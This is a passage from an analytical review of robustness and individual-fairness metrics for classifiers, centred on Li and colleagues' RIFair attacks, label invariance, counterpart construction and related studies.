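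These averages are better evidence about the attacks than about the encoders. If 70.9% of inputs pass AR and 97.4% pass IF, then at least 0.709 + 0.974 − 1 = 68.3% must pass both. The measured RIF score is only 58.8%, so on at least 9.5% of inputs the joint attack found a failure that both separate attacks missed.

Most of the missing failures are probably fairness failures. The dedicated fairness attack found unequal decisions on only 2.6% of inputs, while one of RIFair's searches found them on 19.5%. Even with shared substitution, where different wording can't be the cause, RIFair found three times as many as the fairness attack. If 0.805 replaces 0.974 as the IF score, RIF must lie between 0.514 and 0.709, a range that includes 0.588.

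So the IF scores between 0.971 and 0.977 rank the encoders by the few failures that a weak attack happened to find. The choice of data may also raise these scores. A film review sentence often mentions nobody's race or gender, so its only counterpart is itself and it passes a fairness test automatically unless the evaluator leaves it out.

Li and colleagues also scored each of RIFair's three targeted searches on all three metrics. The same arithmetic then gives the exact share of inputs that failed one test or both:

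| Outcome the search aimed for | AR | IF | RIF | Failed AR only | Failed IF only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust biased | 0.932 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 6.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Unrobust fair | 0.713 | 0.939 | 0.693 | 24.6% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Unrobust biased | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.729 | 7.6% | 0.1% | 19.4% |

If each search ends with one pair of texts per input, the last three columns are the shares of unrobust fair, robust biased and unrobust biased outcomes. The numbers support this reading, since the three searches hit their targets on 18.1%, 24.6% and 19.4% of inputs, close to the 18.0%, 24.7% and 19.5% that Li and colleagues report for separate substitution.

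In the first row, no input failed both tests, while in the last row almost every fairness failure was also a robustness failure. Each search steers the individual's decision towards a right or a wrong answer, so the overlap depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses and is not a finding about the encoders.

The robust biased search aims for a correct decision on the individual, yet 6.8% of inputs in the table ended with both decisions wrong. The unrobust biased search aims for a correct decision on the counterpart, and 7.6% ended with both wrong. The encoder probably misclassified these inputs before any change and continued to do so afterward. If so, about 7 of the 41 points between the average RIF score and a perfect one come from ordinary errors, which an accuracy test would also find.

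### Seven architectures under two sets of attacks

The gaps between models are much larger in the earlier draft, where Li and colleagues compared seven neural networks. Five take tabular data (a multilayer perceptron or MLP, DeepFM, Wide&Deep, AutoInt and TabTransformer) and two take text (a Transformer and BERT). The four datasets covered income, bank marketing, reoffending and employment.

They measured AR with FGSM and IF with ADF, then all three metrics with the gradient version of RIFair. The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better.

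| Model | AR (FGSM) | IF (ADF) | AR (RIFair) | IF (RIFair) | RIF (RIFair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.266 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| AutoInt | 0.502 | 0.171 | 0.348 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| DeepFM | 0.664 | 0.211 | 0.367 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| TabTransformer | 0.742 | 0.172 | 0.365 | 0.749 | 0.751 |
| Transformer | 0.920 | 0.523 | 0.350 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
| MLP | 0.986 | 0.254 | 0.443 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
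| Wide&Deep | 0.971 | 0.328 | 0.313 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

Li and colleagues write that the AR ranking in the first column and the IF ranking in the second "differ substantially". Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The seven differences in rank are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so the correlation is

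1 − 6·10 / (7·(7² − 1)) = 0.82.

The rankings by adversarial robustness (AR) and individual fairness (IF) are fairly similar, as only 1.7% of random orderings would agree this closely. BERT ranks first and AutoInt second in both. The rankings differ most on the Transformer, which is fifth on AR and last on IF, and the MLP, which is last on AR and fifth on IF.

Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, though. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a study of how to score language models' explanations, reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between two scoring methods over 12 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The same calculation for a correlation of 0.82 over seven models gives an interval from about 0.18 to 0.97. The draft's data cannot establish that AR and IF rank models in nearly the same way, but they provide little evidence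 that the rankings differ substantially.

The other columns allow more comparisons:

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| AR (FGSM) and IF (ADF) | 0.82 |
| AR (FGSM) and AR (RIFair) | 0.50 |
| IF (ADF) and IF (RIFair) | 0.86 |
| AR (RIFair) and IF (RIFair) | 0.32 |
| AR (FGSM) and RIF (RIFair) | 0.96 |
| IF (RIFair) and RIF (RIFair) | 1.00 |

Two attacks that both measure AR agree less (0.50) than the attacks that measure AR and IF (0.82). The attacks disagree most clearly on Wide&Deep. FGSM makes it fail AR on 97% of inputs and ADF makes it fail IF on 33%, but RIFair makes it fail AR on 31% and IF on 99%. An evaluator who used only FGSM and ADF would call it fragile but moderately fair, while one who used only RIFair would call it moderately robust but almost completely unfair.

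The RIF ranking is identical to RIFair's IF ranking because RIF attack success is only 0.4 percentage points higher than IF attack success on average, and 0.9 at most. Adding the correct label to the fairness test therefore changed almost nothing in this experiment. The ranking under FGSM, which ignores counterparts, also matches the RIF ranking except that the last two models swap places. BERT is the best of the seven models in all five columns, so anyone choosing the best model would have picked it under any of the metrics.

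The seven models were also tested with two different kinds of input change. A change to a table shifts a number or replaces a category, while a change to a text replaces a word with one whose internal representation is close to the original's. The two may not be equally large, so BERT's lead over the MLP may partly reflect a weaker attack on BERT.

### Does correctness or fairness break first?

The two versions differ on whether attacks break a classifier's correctness or its fairness more easily. In the KDD paper, the dedicated attacks break correctness on 29.1% of inputs and fairness on only 2.6%. In the draft, Li and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make a model unfair than to make it wrong.

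But the draft's dedicated attacks show the same pattern as the KDD paper. FGSM breaks correctness on 72% of inputs on average and ADF breaks fairness on 25%, and correctness breaks more often than fairness in each of the seven models. The draft's conclusion rests on the RIFair columns, where the averages are 32% for correctness and 73% for fairness. Li and colleagues prefer this comparison because RIFair uses the same kind and size of change for both metrics. That is a good reason, but the same comparison in the KDD paper shows more errors than unequal decisions. RIFair's unrobust fair search breaks correctness on 28.7% of inputs there, and none of its searches breaks fairness on more than 19.5%.

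The size of the changes may be one cause. The draft's RIFair makes small shared changes, which tend to leave the two members of a pair on opposite sides of the cutoff, while the KDD version can change enough words to push both over it. FGSM, which changes every feature at once, also produces mostly errors.

The data could be another cause, since race and gender are two of 13 features in the draft's Adult table but only a few words in a biography. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and the Transformer also classify text in the draft, and RIFair still made them unfair far more often than wrong (23% vs. 2% for BERT, and 93% vs. 35% for the Transformer).

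The draft's generated counterparts are also much easier to push into an error than the real records. Robust biased and unrobust biased outcomes differ only in which member of the pair is in the test set, so they would be about equally common if real records and their counterparts were equally easy to attack. They are about equally common in the KDD paper, but in the draft 72% of inputs have a robust biased outcome and only 19% an unrobust biased one. Some of the counterparts may be combinations that the networks rarely saw in training. For example, changing only the gender of a married woman in the Adult data produces a man whose relationship is "wife". The draft's fairness failures may therefore partly measure how networks handle odd records.

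Li and colleagues changed the attack, the models and three of the four datasets between the two versions, so their results don't isolate the effect of each change. Running the KDD attack on the draft's BERT model and datasets would be a simple first step.

### Do errors and unfair decisions affect the same people?

A joint score adds the most information if the inputs that fail AR differ from those that fail IF. An independent study, *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025), suggests that the two groups overlap, at least before any attack. It used 14 datasets common in fairness research, including Adult and bank marketing. The classifiers were Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each outcome from a diagram of how the features depend on one another.

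For each person in the test set, they tried every combination of the sensitive attributes and recorded the largest change in the predicted probability. If Ana's approval probability is 0.57 and it ranges from 0.50 to 0.60 across her counterparts, her value is 0.07. They then sorted the people by this value, divided them into ten equal groups and computed the accuracy in each. On Adult, the network's overall accuracy was about 84%, and accuracy fell clearly from the groups with the most stable predictions to those with the least stable.

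On eight of the datasets, the learned networks ignored the sensitive attributes, so every value was zero. Antonucci and colleagues retrained those networks with every feature connected to the outcome. The same pattern appeared, though less clearly on datasets where the networks predicted poorly.

In two sets of figures from Li and colleagues, correct decisions were fair more often than wrong ones. On the Ctrip hotel data in *Accurate Fairness*, 62% of the network's correct decisions were fair, compared with 33% of its wrong ones. On the unaltered test set in the KDD draft, the shares were 97% and 88%.

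Antonucci and colleagues stress that their result is only a correlation, which a simple mechanism could produce. Suppose that being male adds 0.5 to the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal). Changing "female" to "male" would then raise an approval probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but one of 0.95 only to 0.97. So predictions near the cutoff move most when a sensitive attribute changes, and these are also the predictions that any classifier most often gets wrong. An evaluator could check this explanation by comparing people with the same predicted probability. If accuracy still fell as predictions became less stable, uncertainty alone couldn't account for the correlation.

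The draft's RIFair results show an even stronger overlap under attack. On average, 31.6% of inputs fail AR, and nearly all of these (31.1% of inputs) also fail IF, though possibly through a different change. Among the inputs that pass AR, 61% fail IF. A robustness test with this attack would therefore miss most of the IF failures, while a fairness test would find almost all of the AR failures.

### Improving a score by editing the test set

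Li and colleagues used the draft's altered inputs for another experiment, which left the classifier as it was and edited the test set. On the original test set, accuracy was 0.844 and individual fairness 0.953. They then replaced test items that the classifier got wrong with altered versions that it got right. The effect on the outcomes was:

| Test set | Accuracy | Fairness | Robust fair | Robust biased | Unrobust fair | Unrobust biased |
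|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 0.953 | 0.816 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.019 |
| Edited to raise accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.163 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Edited to lower accuracy and raise fairness | 0.679 | 0.971 | 0.665 | 0.014 | 0.306 | 0.016 |

In the second row, accuracy is almost perfect, but fairness has dropped by 11.6 points. Most of the people the classifier used to get wrong are now classified correctly, while their counterparts are classified wrongly. In the third row, the edits make the classifier wrong about both members of so many pairs that it looks fairer, even though it is wrong about almost a third of the items.

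The share of people with a robust fair outcome rises only from 0.816 to 0.837 when accuracy rises from 0.844 to 0.9998. A joint score is therefore harder to inflate, a practical advantage that does not depend on how it ranks classifiers. When Li and colleagues tried to raise accuracy and fairness together, accuracy improved only slightly.

They describe the edits as affecting a small subset of the items, but raising accuracy to 0.9998 meant replacing almost every item the classifier got wrong, about 16% of the test set, and the third row needed changes to at least 17%. The manipulation also requires control of the test set. A bank that sent an auditor its own test file could try it, but it would not work if the auditor drew the applications at random from the bank's records.

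### Evidence from other researchers

Nobody outside the group appears to have ranked classifiers on all three metrics or repeated the rankings in either version. Several independent studies do compare classifiers on parts of the question, and some include error bars, which the KDD paper lacks.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the Adult data three times each, with a different random seed and data split each time. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high earners and on low earners. The network scored higher on unaltered records, 78.3% to 76.5%, but the logistic regression scored higher after a PGD attack on six numeric features, 64.1% to 62.8%. Both gaps are larger than the standard deviations across the three runs, which were at most half a percentage point.

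Neither classifier received the person's sex as an input, so under shared perturbations both would score 1 on IF, and their RIF and AR rankings would match. Under attack, both classifiers still predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by about 24 percentage points. The difference between the two classifiers' gaps was smaller than the variation between runs.

The best independent evidence that accuracy and fairness can rank classifiers differently concerns large language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them as detectors of hate speech. Their balanced accuracies on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences, were nearly equal, between 0.953 and 0.966. Swapping only the group that a hateful sentence targeted reversed the decision on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates for the model Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.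 The 95% intervals for Hy4 (7.4 to 13.8) and MiniMax (0.0 to 2.2) are far apart, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be chance. The correct answer is "hateful" whichever group the sentence attacks, so each reversal also contains an error. The test is close to RIF, except that the swap is the only perturbation.

A count of reversed decisions can also exaggerate unfairness. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran the control that the KDD experiments lack. They tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, while keeping the gender and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. Someone who saw only the first number would think the model was biased, but it was about equally sensitive to the paraphrase.

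Yang and colleagues then repeated a published analysis of gender and writing style in medical triage, comparing the original edits with paraphrases that changed as many words. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed an effect larger than the paraphrase's, and none of the five involved gender. With only 100 patient descriptions, the study could have missed small effects.

On Bias in Bios, one of the four KDD datasets, two versions of the language model Qwen3 did show gender bias when deciding whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. For the larger version, changing the person's gender reversed only 0.7 percentage points more decisions than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The models' log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the decision. An IF score based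 on hard labels would be close to perfect here and would miss a small bias that consistently runs in one direction.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found the same gap between accuracy and consistency in a commercial setting. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, they used 3,000 real transcripts to test 18 language models that judge how well call-centre workers handle customers. Changes that should not matter reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of a model's yes-or-no judgments. The models' accuracy ranged from 66% to 94%, and the researchers report that fairness did not track accuracy. Their fairness score is broader than IF and also covers robustness to rewording, because they varied politeness, formality and information about past performance as well as the worker's apparent gender, ethnicity or religion. Changing formality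 alone reversed about 7% of judgments on average.

Some models get good consistency scores because they respond to very little in the input. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 gave each clinical case one fixed severity rating, regardless of the patient's identity or the random seed. The models in that study used only two to four different severity ratings altogether. A coarse scale hides differences in treatment that a finer one might show, so a model can rank higher on fairness because its ratings are less precise.

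The ranking can also depend on which correct answers are common in the test set. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) asked nine language models whether sentences describe something fair or unfair, and reworded each sentence in 27 ways. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B almost never changed their answer when the correct label was "fair", but often switched to "fair" when the correct label was "unfair". LLaMA 3B was the least stable of the nine on the "fair" sentences but one of the more stable on the "unfair" ones. GPT-4o would therefore rank well above LLaMA 3B on a test set of mostly fair sentences, but could rank below it on a test set of mostly unfair ones.

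## Who counts as similar, and which changes leave the correct answer unchanged?

The rankings above all assume that the evaluator knows the correct answer for an input that an attack has changed. Ana's file with an income of 40,900 has no recorded answer, so the evaluator reuses the "approve" from her original file. Label invariance is the assumption that the reused answer is correct, and each metric relies on it differently. Adversarial robustness (AR) assumes that a perturbation does not change the correct answer. Individual fairness (IF) does not use the correct answer, but requiring the same decision for Ana and her male copy makes sense only if the same decision is correct for both. Robust individual fairness (RIF) needs both assumptions.

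### Correct for which file?

An evaluator can compare the decision on a changed file with the correct answer for either the original file or the changed file. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes these as two definitions of an adversarial example that partly contradict each other. The first requires only the labels in the test set, while the second requires the correct answer for every file the attack could produce, which a bank doesn't have. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), most of the literature uses the first.

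*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives two conditions under which checking for changed predictions finds the same errors as comparing each prediction with the true answer for the changed input. The classifier must be right about the original input, and all nearby inputs must have the same true answer as the original. The second condition fails near a true boundary. Classifier A in the twelve-applicant example is the true rule, but it scored only 0.67 on AR because some allowed changes carry an applicant across the real cutoff. Judged by the true answer for each changed file, A would score 1, and classifier B, which tied with it, would drop to 0.50.

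### Changes that turn a 3 into a 5

A test that keeps the original answer after the correct one has changed can also reward a classifier for being wrong. Suppose the evaluator lets incomes vary by 20,000. Ana probably couldn't repay a loan of 15,000 if she earned 21,000 a year, so the correct answer would become "refuse". A classifier that approves her across the whole range would still pass.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such cases among handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program found the closest match among images of other digits, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used that match to turn the original into a different digit within the allowed change. Forty people labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, at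 least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 images. The same was true of 88% of the 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

They tested these images on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Consistent with the guarantee, the classifier gave the original label to 96 of the 100 images. But its labels matched the people's on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the images altered by hand. By the usual definition it was one of the most robust digit classifiers of its time, but part of that robustness consisted of keeping the original label after the digit had changed, such as labeling a 5 as a 3.

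The problem was worse in more robust networks. Among the images that people had relabelled under the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with them on 51%, while the five defended networks agreed on between 8% and 27%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often than those trained to withstand smaller ones.

A smaller limit helps with this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones, so no single limit separates them. In their example, replacing a goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple changes the image by the same amount as random noise that nobody would notice. They also prove that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always place two applicants who deserve the same decision closer together than two who deserve different ones, so a bank that had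 it could decide every case correctly by copying the correct decision for the nearest applicant it already knew about.

The problem also occurs at the limits used in normal tests, which are much smaller than 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, about 0.03. Their best network withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of 10,000 test images, then a record. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled it. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong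 answer as the network.

Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. This corrected score is probably too high. An image with an invalid altered version may also have a valid one that fools the network, and dropping the image removes that failure too. The team also reviewed only the failures. The results on digits suggest that the network may be marked correct on some images because it ignores changes that should have altered its answer, and the team did not check for such cases. The reviewers were also few and not independent. Still, label invariance was false for at least some of the errors in a standard benchmark, and the gain of about six points is twice the improvement that made the network a record holder.

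### Estimating the new answer

RobustFair estimated the correct answer for each changed file, and Li and colleagues presented this as the first method to do so. It starts from the classifier's loss on the original file and uses the gradient g to predict the loss after a change δ. With squared error as the loss, the estimated answer y* solves

(y* − f(v + δ))² = (y − f(v))² + g·δ,

and of the two solutions the method takes the one closer to y.

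Suppose the correct answer for Ana is 1 and the classifier gives her 0.80, so the loss is 0.04. According to the gradient, a change will lower the output by 0.10, which adds 0.04 to the loss. If the output does fall to 0.70, the estimated answer is 0.70 + √0.08 = 0.98, which is the original label with a small approximation error. This happens because the gradient describes how the loss changes while y stays fixed. The right-hand side therefore approximates the error against the old answer, and solving for y* gives roughly that answer.

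The estimate differs from the original label only when the classifier's output changes by a different amount than its gradient predicts. If the same change lowers the output to 0.15, the estimate is 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.43, which rounds to "refuse". The classifier also refuses, so the sudden drop in its output would count as a correct decision. The formula contains no information about whether Ana would repay, so a real change in the correct answer can't affect the estimate.

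Other models could vote on the new answer instead. This removes the circularity, since the classifier under test has no vote, but different models make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network sometimes fool another. Even a capable model can label altered inputs poorly. On the 2,629 images that Bartoldson and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time, compared with about 64% on average for the three people.

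### Allowing only changes that keep the meaning

The KDD version of RIFair restricts the changes so that it doesn't have to estimate the correct answer for the altered text. Li and colleagues take the 1,000 most frequent words in their texts and use the language model Qwen2.5 to generate 10 to 20 synonyms of each. A second model, DeBERTa-v3, then estimates the probability that the original sentence entails the altered one, meaning that the altered sentence must be true if the original is, and the probability of the reverse. The attack may use the synonym only if the product of the two probabilities is at least 0.8, so two probabilities of 0.9 just pass.

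Many earlier text attacks used cosine similarity, which measures how close two words lie in a language model's internal representation. Words about the same topic lie close together even if they mean different things. In the KDD paper, "China" and "Guangzhou" have a cosine similarity of 0.88 but an entailment score of 0.08. Somebody from Guangzhou is from China, but the reverse doesn't follow. A cosine filter with a threshold of 0.8 would accept this pair but reject "Cambodia" and "Kampuchea", which name the same country and have a cosine similarity of 0.75.

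To see how much the filter matters, Li and colleagues ran RIFair on the Adult data with each filter, both with a threshold of 0.8:

| | Cosine filter | Entailment filter |
|---|---|---|
| RIF, average of four encoders | 0.513 | 0.694 |
| RIF, BERT | 0.560 | 0.701 |
| RIF, RoBERTa | 0.492 | 0.700 |
| RIF, DistilBERT | 0.527 | 0.688 |
| RIF, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.471 | 0.688 |
| Entailment score of the altered texts | 0.330 | 0.978 |
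| Rating by a language model, 0 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.60 |

Changing only the definition of a harmless change, from cosine similarity to entailment, removed more than a third of the failures. It also narrowed the spread between encoders from nine points to just over one. An evaluator using cosine similarity would conclude that BERT is clearly better than DeBERTa-v3, while one using entailment would call them equal.

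The two quality scores are weaker evidence for the new filter than they look. DeBERTa-v3 chose the synonyms and also supplied the entailment scores, so texts that passed it were bound to score well. Qwen2.5 wrote the synonyms and also gave the ratings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that entailment models can be biased and can disagree with people, but they leave human review to future work. A small review would take little work. If 306 of 1,000 inputs fail, having people relabel 100 randomly chosen failures would estimate the share that are invalid to within about ten percentage points.

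The missing 18 points also can't all be false alarms. Calling somebody's home country "Guangzhou" changes the meaning of the text but hardly changes what that person earns. The filter tests whether the meaning stays the same, which is a stricter test than whether the correct answer does. It would reject changing Ana's income from 41,000 to 40,900 because both figures can't be exactly true, although the difference wouldn't matter to a loan officer. A RIF score from this text attack is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles small factual changes, which are what the attacks on tables test.

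*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparable approach for images. It calls label preservation a subtle assumption behind the classical definition, and uses a model of natural variation in, for example, weather, contrast or background colour instead of allowing any change up to a certain size. As with the synonyms, someone has to decide in advance which kinds of change are harmless.

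### "28 years of age years old"

Texts that pass the entailment filter can still be oddly worded. In the published examples, applicants are "28 years of age years old", work "Forty Hours hours per week" and have "no capital gain manifestation". Entailment concerns truth and not style, so odd wording is no reason for the filter to reject a text. The filter also builds one list of synonyms per word and scores each synonym in a template sentence, before the attack combines several of them in the same text.

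A classifier that changes its answer because of a clumsy sentence has still made a mistake, since the woman in the example earns the same however badly somebody describes her. But the odd phrasing affects what the score predicts about real use. Applicants who type their own descriptions will produce some strange phrases, though probably not these. If a program fills in the sentences from a database, as it did for the Adult texts, "years of age years old" will never occur. An evaluator could report two RIF scores, one for all accepted texts and one for those that a reader would believe a person had written.

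### Counterparts are different people

The argument for keeping the original answer is strongest for a paraphrase, because both texts describe the same person. A counterpart, meaning a copy of a person with a different race or gender, is somebody else. The labels in the Adult dataset record what actual people earned, and no such fact exists for a counterpart. An evaluator who gives the counterpart the same label is often making a moral claim that the attribute should make no difference, rather than reporting a finding that it makes none.

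On some datasets, the claim that changing gender leaves the correct answer unchanged is also factually true. In Bias in Bios, where the label is occupation, changing "he" to "she" in an economist's biography doesn't change the correct label. On Adult, the claim is doubtful. Women in the data earn less than men with similar records, so the most accurate predictor of income would sometimes give different answers for a woman and an otherwise identical man, and RIF would count one of those answers as an error. An evaluator who wants that result is testing whether the classifier avoids reproducing a pay gap, and should say so.

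Age is the hardest case. The earlier experiments treated it as sensitive, so a 45-year-old manager with a doctorate has an 18-year-old counterpart with the same doctorate and job. If such a person existed, the 45-year-old's recorded income would be a poor guide to theirs. Law and custom also permit some uses of age and not others. RIF as published treats every value in I(v) equally, so one implausible counterpart can decide the result for a person. Evaluators can drop combinations that do not occur in reality, but then they have to publish the list of those they kept, since testing fewer combinations can raise the score.

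### What flipping an attribute leaves untouched

Changing only a person's recorded gender or race leaves proxies unchanged, such as a neighbourhood that reveals race. In text, RIFair finds sensitive words from a fixed list, so a classifier's score depends on which words the list includes. Li and colleagues want to extend the list to expressions of several words. If a biography says "she captained the women's rowing team" and the list contains only "she", the counterpart describes a man who captained the women's team. A classifier that relies on "women's" will treat both texts alike and pass. If the list also contains "women's", the counterpart describes a man who captained the men's team, which is probably the comparison the evaluator wanted.

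The same problem arises in a bank's tables, where the features aren't words. Suppose women in Ana's region have on average two years fewer in their current job because they take more breaks to care for children, and the bank approves anyone with at least seven years. Ana has six. Changing only the gender in her record leaves her with six, so the bank refuses both versions and passes the flip test.

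An evaluator can also use a causal model, a diagram with equations that shows which features influence which others, to work out what Ana's file would have looked like if she had been a man. Ehyaei and colleagues derive counterparts this way. In this example, the male version has eight years in his job and the bank approves him, so the classifier fails this test even though it passed the flip test.

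The bank can't easily satisfy both tests. If it adds two years to every woman's record, it treats Ana as having eight years and gives her the loan, like her causal counterpart. But it still refuses her flipped copy, a man with six years, so those two now get different decisions. Only a classifier that ignores time in the job, or whose cutoff lies far from both applicants, passes both tests. Evaluators therefore need to report which kind of counterpart they used for an IF score, because the choice can reverse the result.

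RIF makes the causal version harder to apply, because it requires the same correct answer for Ana and her male counterpart. If people with eight years in a job repay more often than people with six, the two may have different correct answers. The evaluator must then claim that Ana should be treated like someone with a better record because the gap between their records is itself unfair. Many people would accept this claim for breaks taken to raise children, but fewer would for other causes. Causal models also depend on assumptions that data alone rarely settle, and two experts who assume different causal links will produce different counterparts for the same applicant.

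### Measuring similarity, and measuring it slightly wrong

Dwork and colleagues' original proposal covers proxies in principle, because their distance applies to any two people. A regulator could give time in a job little weight in that distance and neighbourhood none. An evaluator can also learn the distance from data, by asking people which pairs of applicants are comparable and fitting a weight for each feature so that the comparable pairs end up close together.

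The fitted weights then reflect the judgements of the people who compared the pairs. If they see a career break as a sign of unreliability, the learned distance will place Ana far from a man without one, and a classifier may treat the two very differently and still pass. The philosopher Will Fleisher warned in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that learned distances risk encoding people's implicit bias.

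Small errors in a distance matter much less than a bias of this kind, at least for probabilities. Suppose the distance in use is never wrong by more than η. A classifier that satisfies the condition with the flawed distance d then satisfies

D(f(u), f(w)) ≤ K·d*(u, w) + K·η

for the right distance d*. If K is 1 and η is 0.05, the worst consequence is an extra difference of five percentage points between two people's chances of approval. The result has the same form as the looser condition that Wu and colleagues used, with K·η in place of their fixed allowance β.

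With hard labels, the two members of a pair must receive the same label only when K·d is below 1, so a small measurement error matters only for pairs near that threshold. If a 3% error turns a true value of 0.98 into 1.01, the requirement no longer applies to that pair, while the same error changes nothing for a pair at 0.50. The effect on a score depends on how many pairs lie close to 1. Testing only counterparts, which are at distance zero, avoids the problem but leaves out comparisons with everyone else.

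### When the recorded answers are biased

AR and RIF both compare decisions with recorded answers, which can be systematically wrong. The standard example is the COMPAS data, which Li and colleagues used for their experiments on reoffending. These data record whether the justice system caught a defendant for a new offence, not whether the defendant committed one, so heavier policing of some neighbourhoods skews the labels.

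Suppose 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong for this reason. A classifier that is right about everyone under every change fails on those 50, so its AR and RIF are at most 0.95. A classifier that has learned the pattern of arrests could score 1 on both. This 0.05 advantage for the worse classifier is larger than any difference in AR between the encoders in the KDD paper. Both classifiers can score 1 on IF, because IF doesn't depend on the label.

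Biased labels can also make RIF impossible to satisfy. If a Black defendant and a white defendant have identical records, they are counterparts, but the data may mark the first as a reoffender and the second as not. RIF for the first then requires the classifier to predict "will reoffend" for both, and RIF for the second requires "will not" for both, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. Evaluators can search a test set for such pairs before running any attack, to learn how many RIF failures no classifier could avoid. The pairs don't prove bias, since two people with the same record can behave differently, but if those with the unfavorable label mostly belong to one group, that is a reason to examine the labels.

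IF doesn't use the labels, so bad records don't distort it as a test, but a classifier trained on those records will still learn their bias. An evaluator who distrusts the labels can give IF more weight than the other two scores, but will then no longer notice when everybody gets the wrong answer.

### Is treating similar people alike what fairness means?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness and should be one tool among several. One of his reasons is that a system can treat similar people alike and still treat them all unfairly. RIF was designed to address a version of this objection, since a classifier that refuses everyone no longer gets a perfect score. But RIF uses recorded labels to judge whether decisions are correct, so it addresses the objection only to the extent that those labels are accurate.

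Another of his reasons is that somebody must make moral judgements before the test can start. Calling Ana and her neighbour similar for the purposes of a loan already decides which differences may count. So the condition can't explain what fairness is, because it takes the answer as an input. Dwork and colleagues, who wanted the distance to be public, would probably accept much of this. A test that forces a bank to write down its judgements is useful even if it can't supply them. Tramèr and colleagues' mathematical result about perfect distances suggests something similar, although the requirement is weaker for a fairness distance, which doesn't have to settle every decision.

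Fleisher also doubts that a single number can express similarity when the values involved have no common scale. Nobody can say how many years of experience make up for a missing degree or a caring responsibility. The flip test avoids this objection because it compares only counterparts that match in every feature that would need weighing. It therefore doesn't compare Ana with her neighbour, or with the man who has eight years in his job, so the score leaves out the cases where people disagree most about fairness.

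In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Reuben Binns argues that individual fairness conflicts with individual justice, the legal ideal that a judge should decide each case on its own circumstances. Two applicants with identical files may differ in something the files omit, and individual justice would then allow different decisions, which individual fairness forbids. One can reply that a classifier has only the files to go on, so treating identical files differently would be arbitrary. This is a reason for classifiers to be consistent, but it doesn't settle whether a classifier should be deciding the case.

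Binns's main argument is that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, since the same views about equality can motivate both. In Ana's case, an evaluator who thinks women have shorter tenure because of an unfair burden will count her six years as similar to a man's eight, and approval rates for women will rise as a result. One who thinks tenure reflects free choices will compare her with a man who has six. The two evaluators disagree about what causes the gap in tenure, and neither a lower error rate nor a stronger attack can show which of them is right.

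## Does training a classifier to pass one metric help it pass the others?

When an attack finds failures, developers usually repair the classifier with adversarial training. They add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels and train the classifier again. Retraining also tests whether adversarial robustness (AR) and individual fairness (IF) measure the same property. If they do, training a classifier to withstand robustness attacks should also make it fairer, and training it to be fairer should also make it more robust. In the published experiments, this happens only some of the time.

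### How the training works

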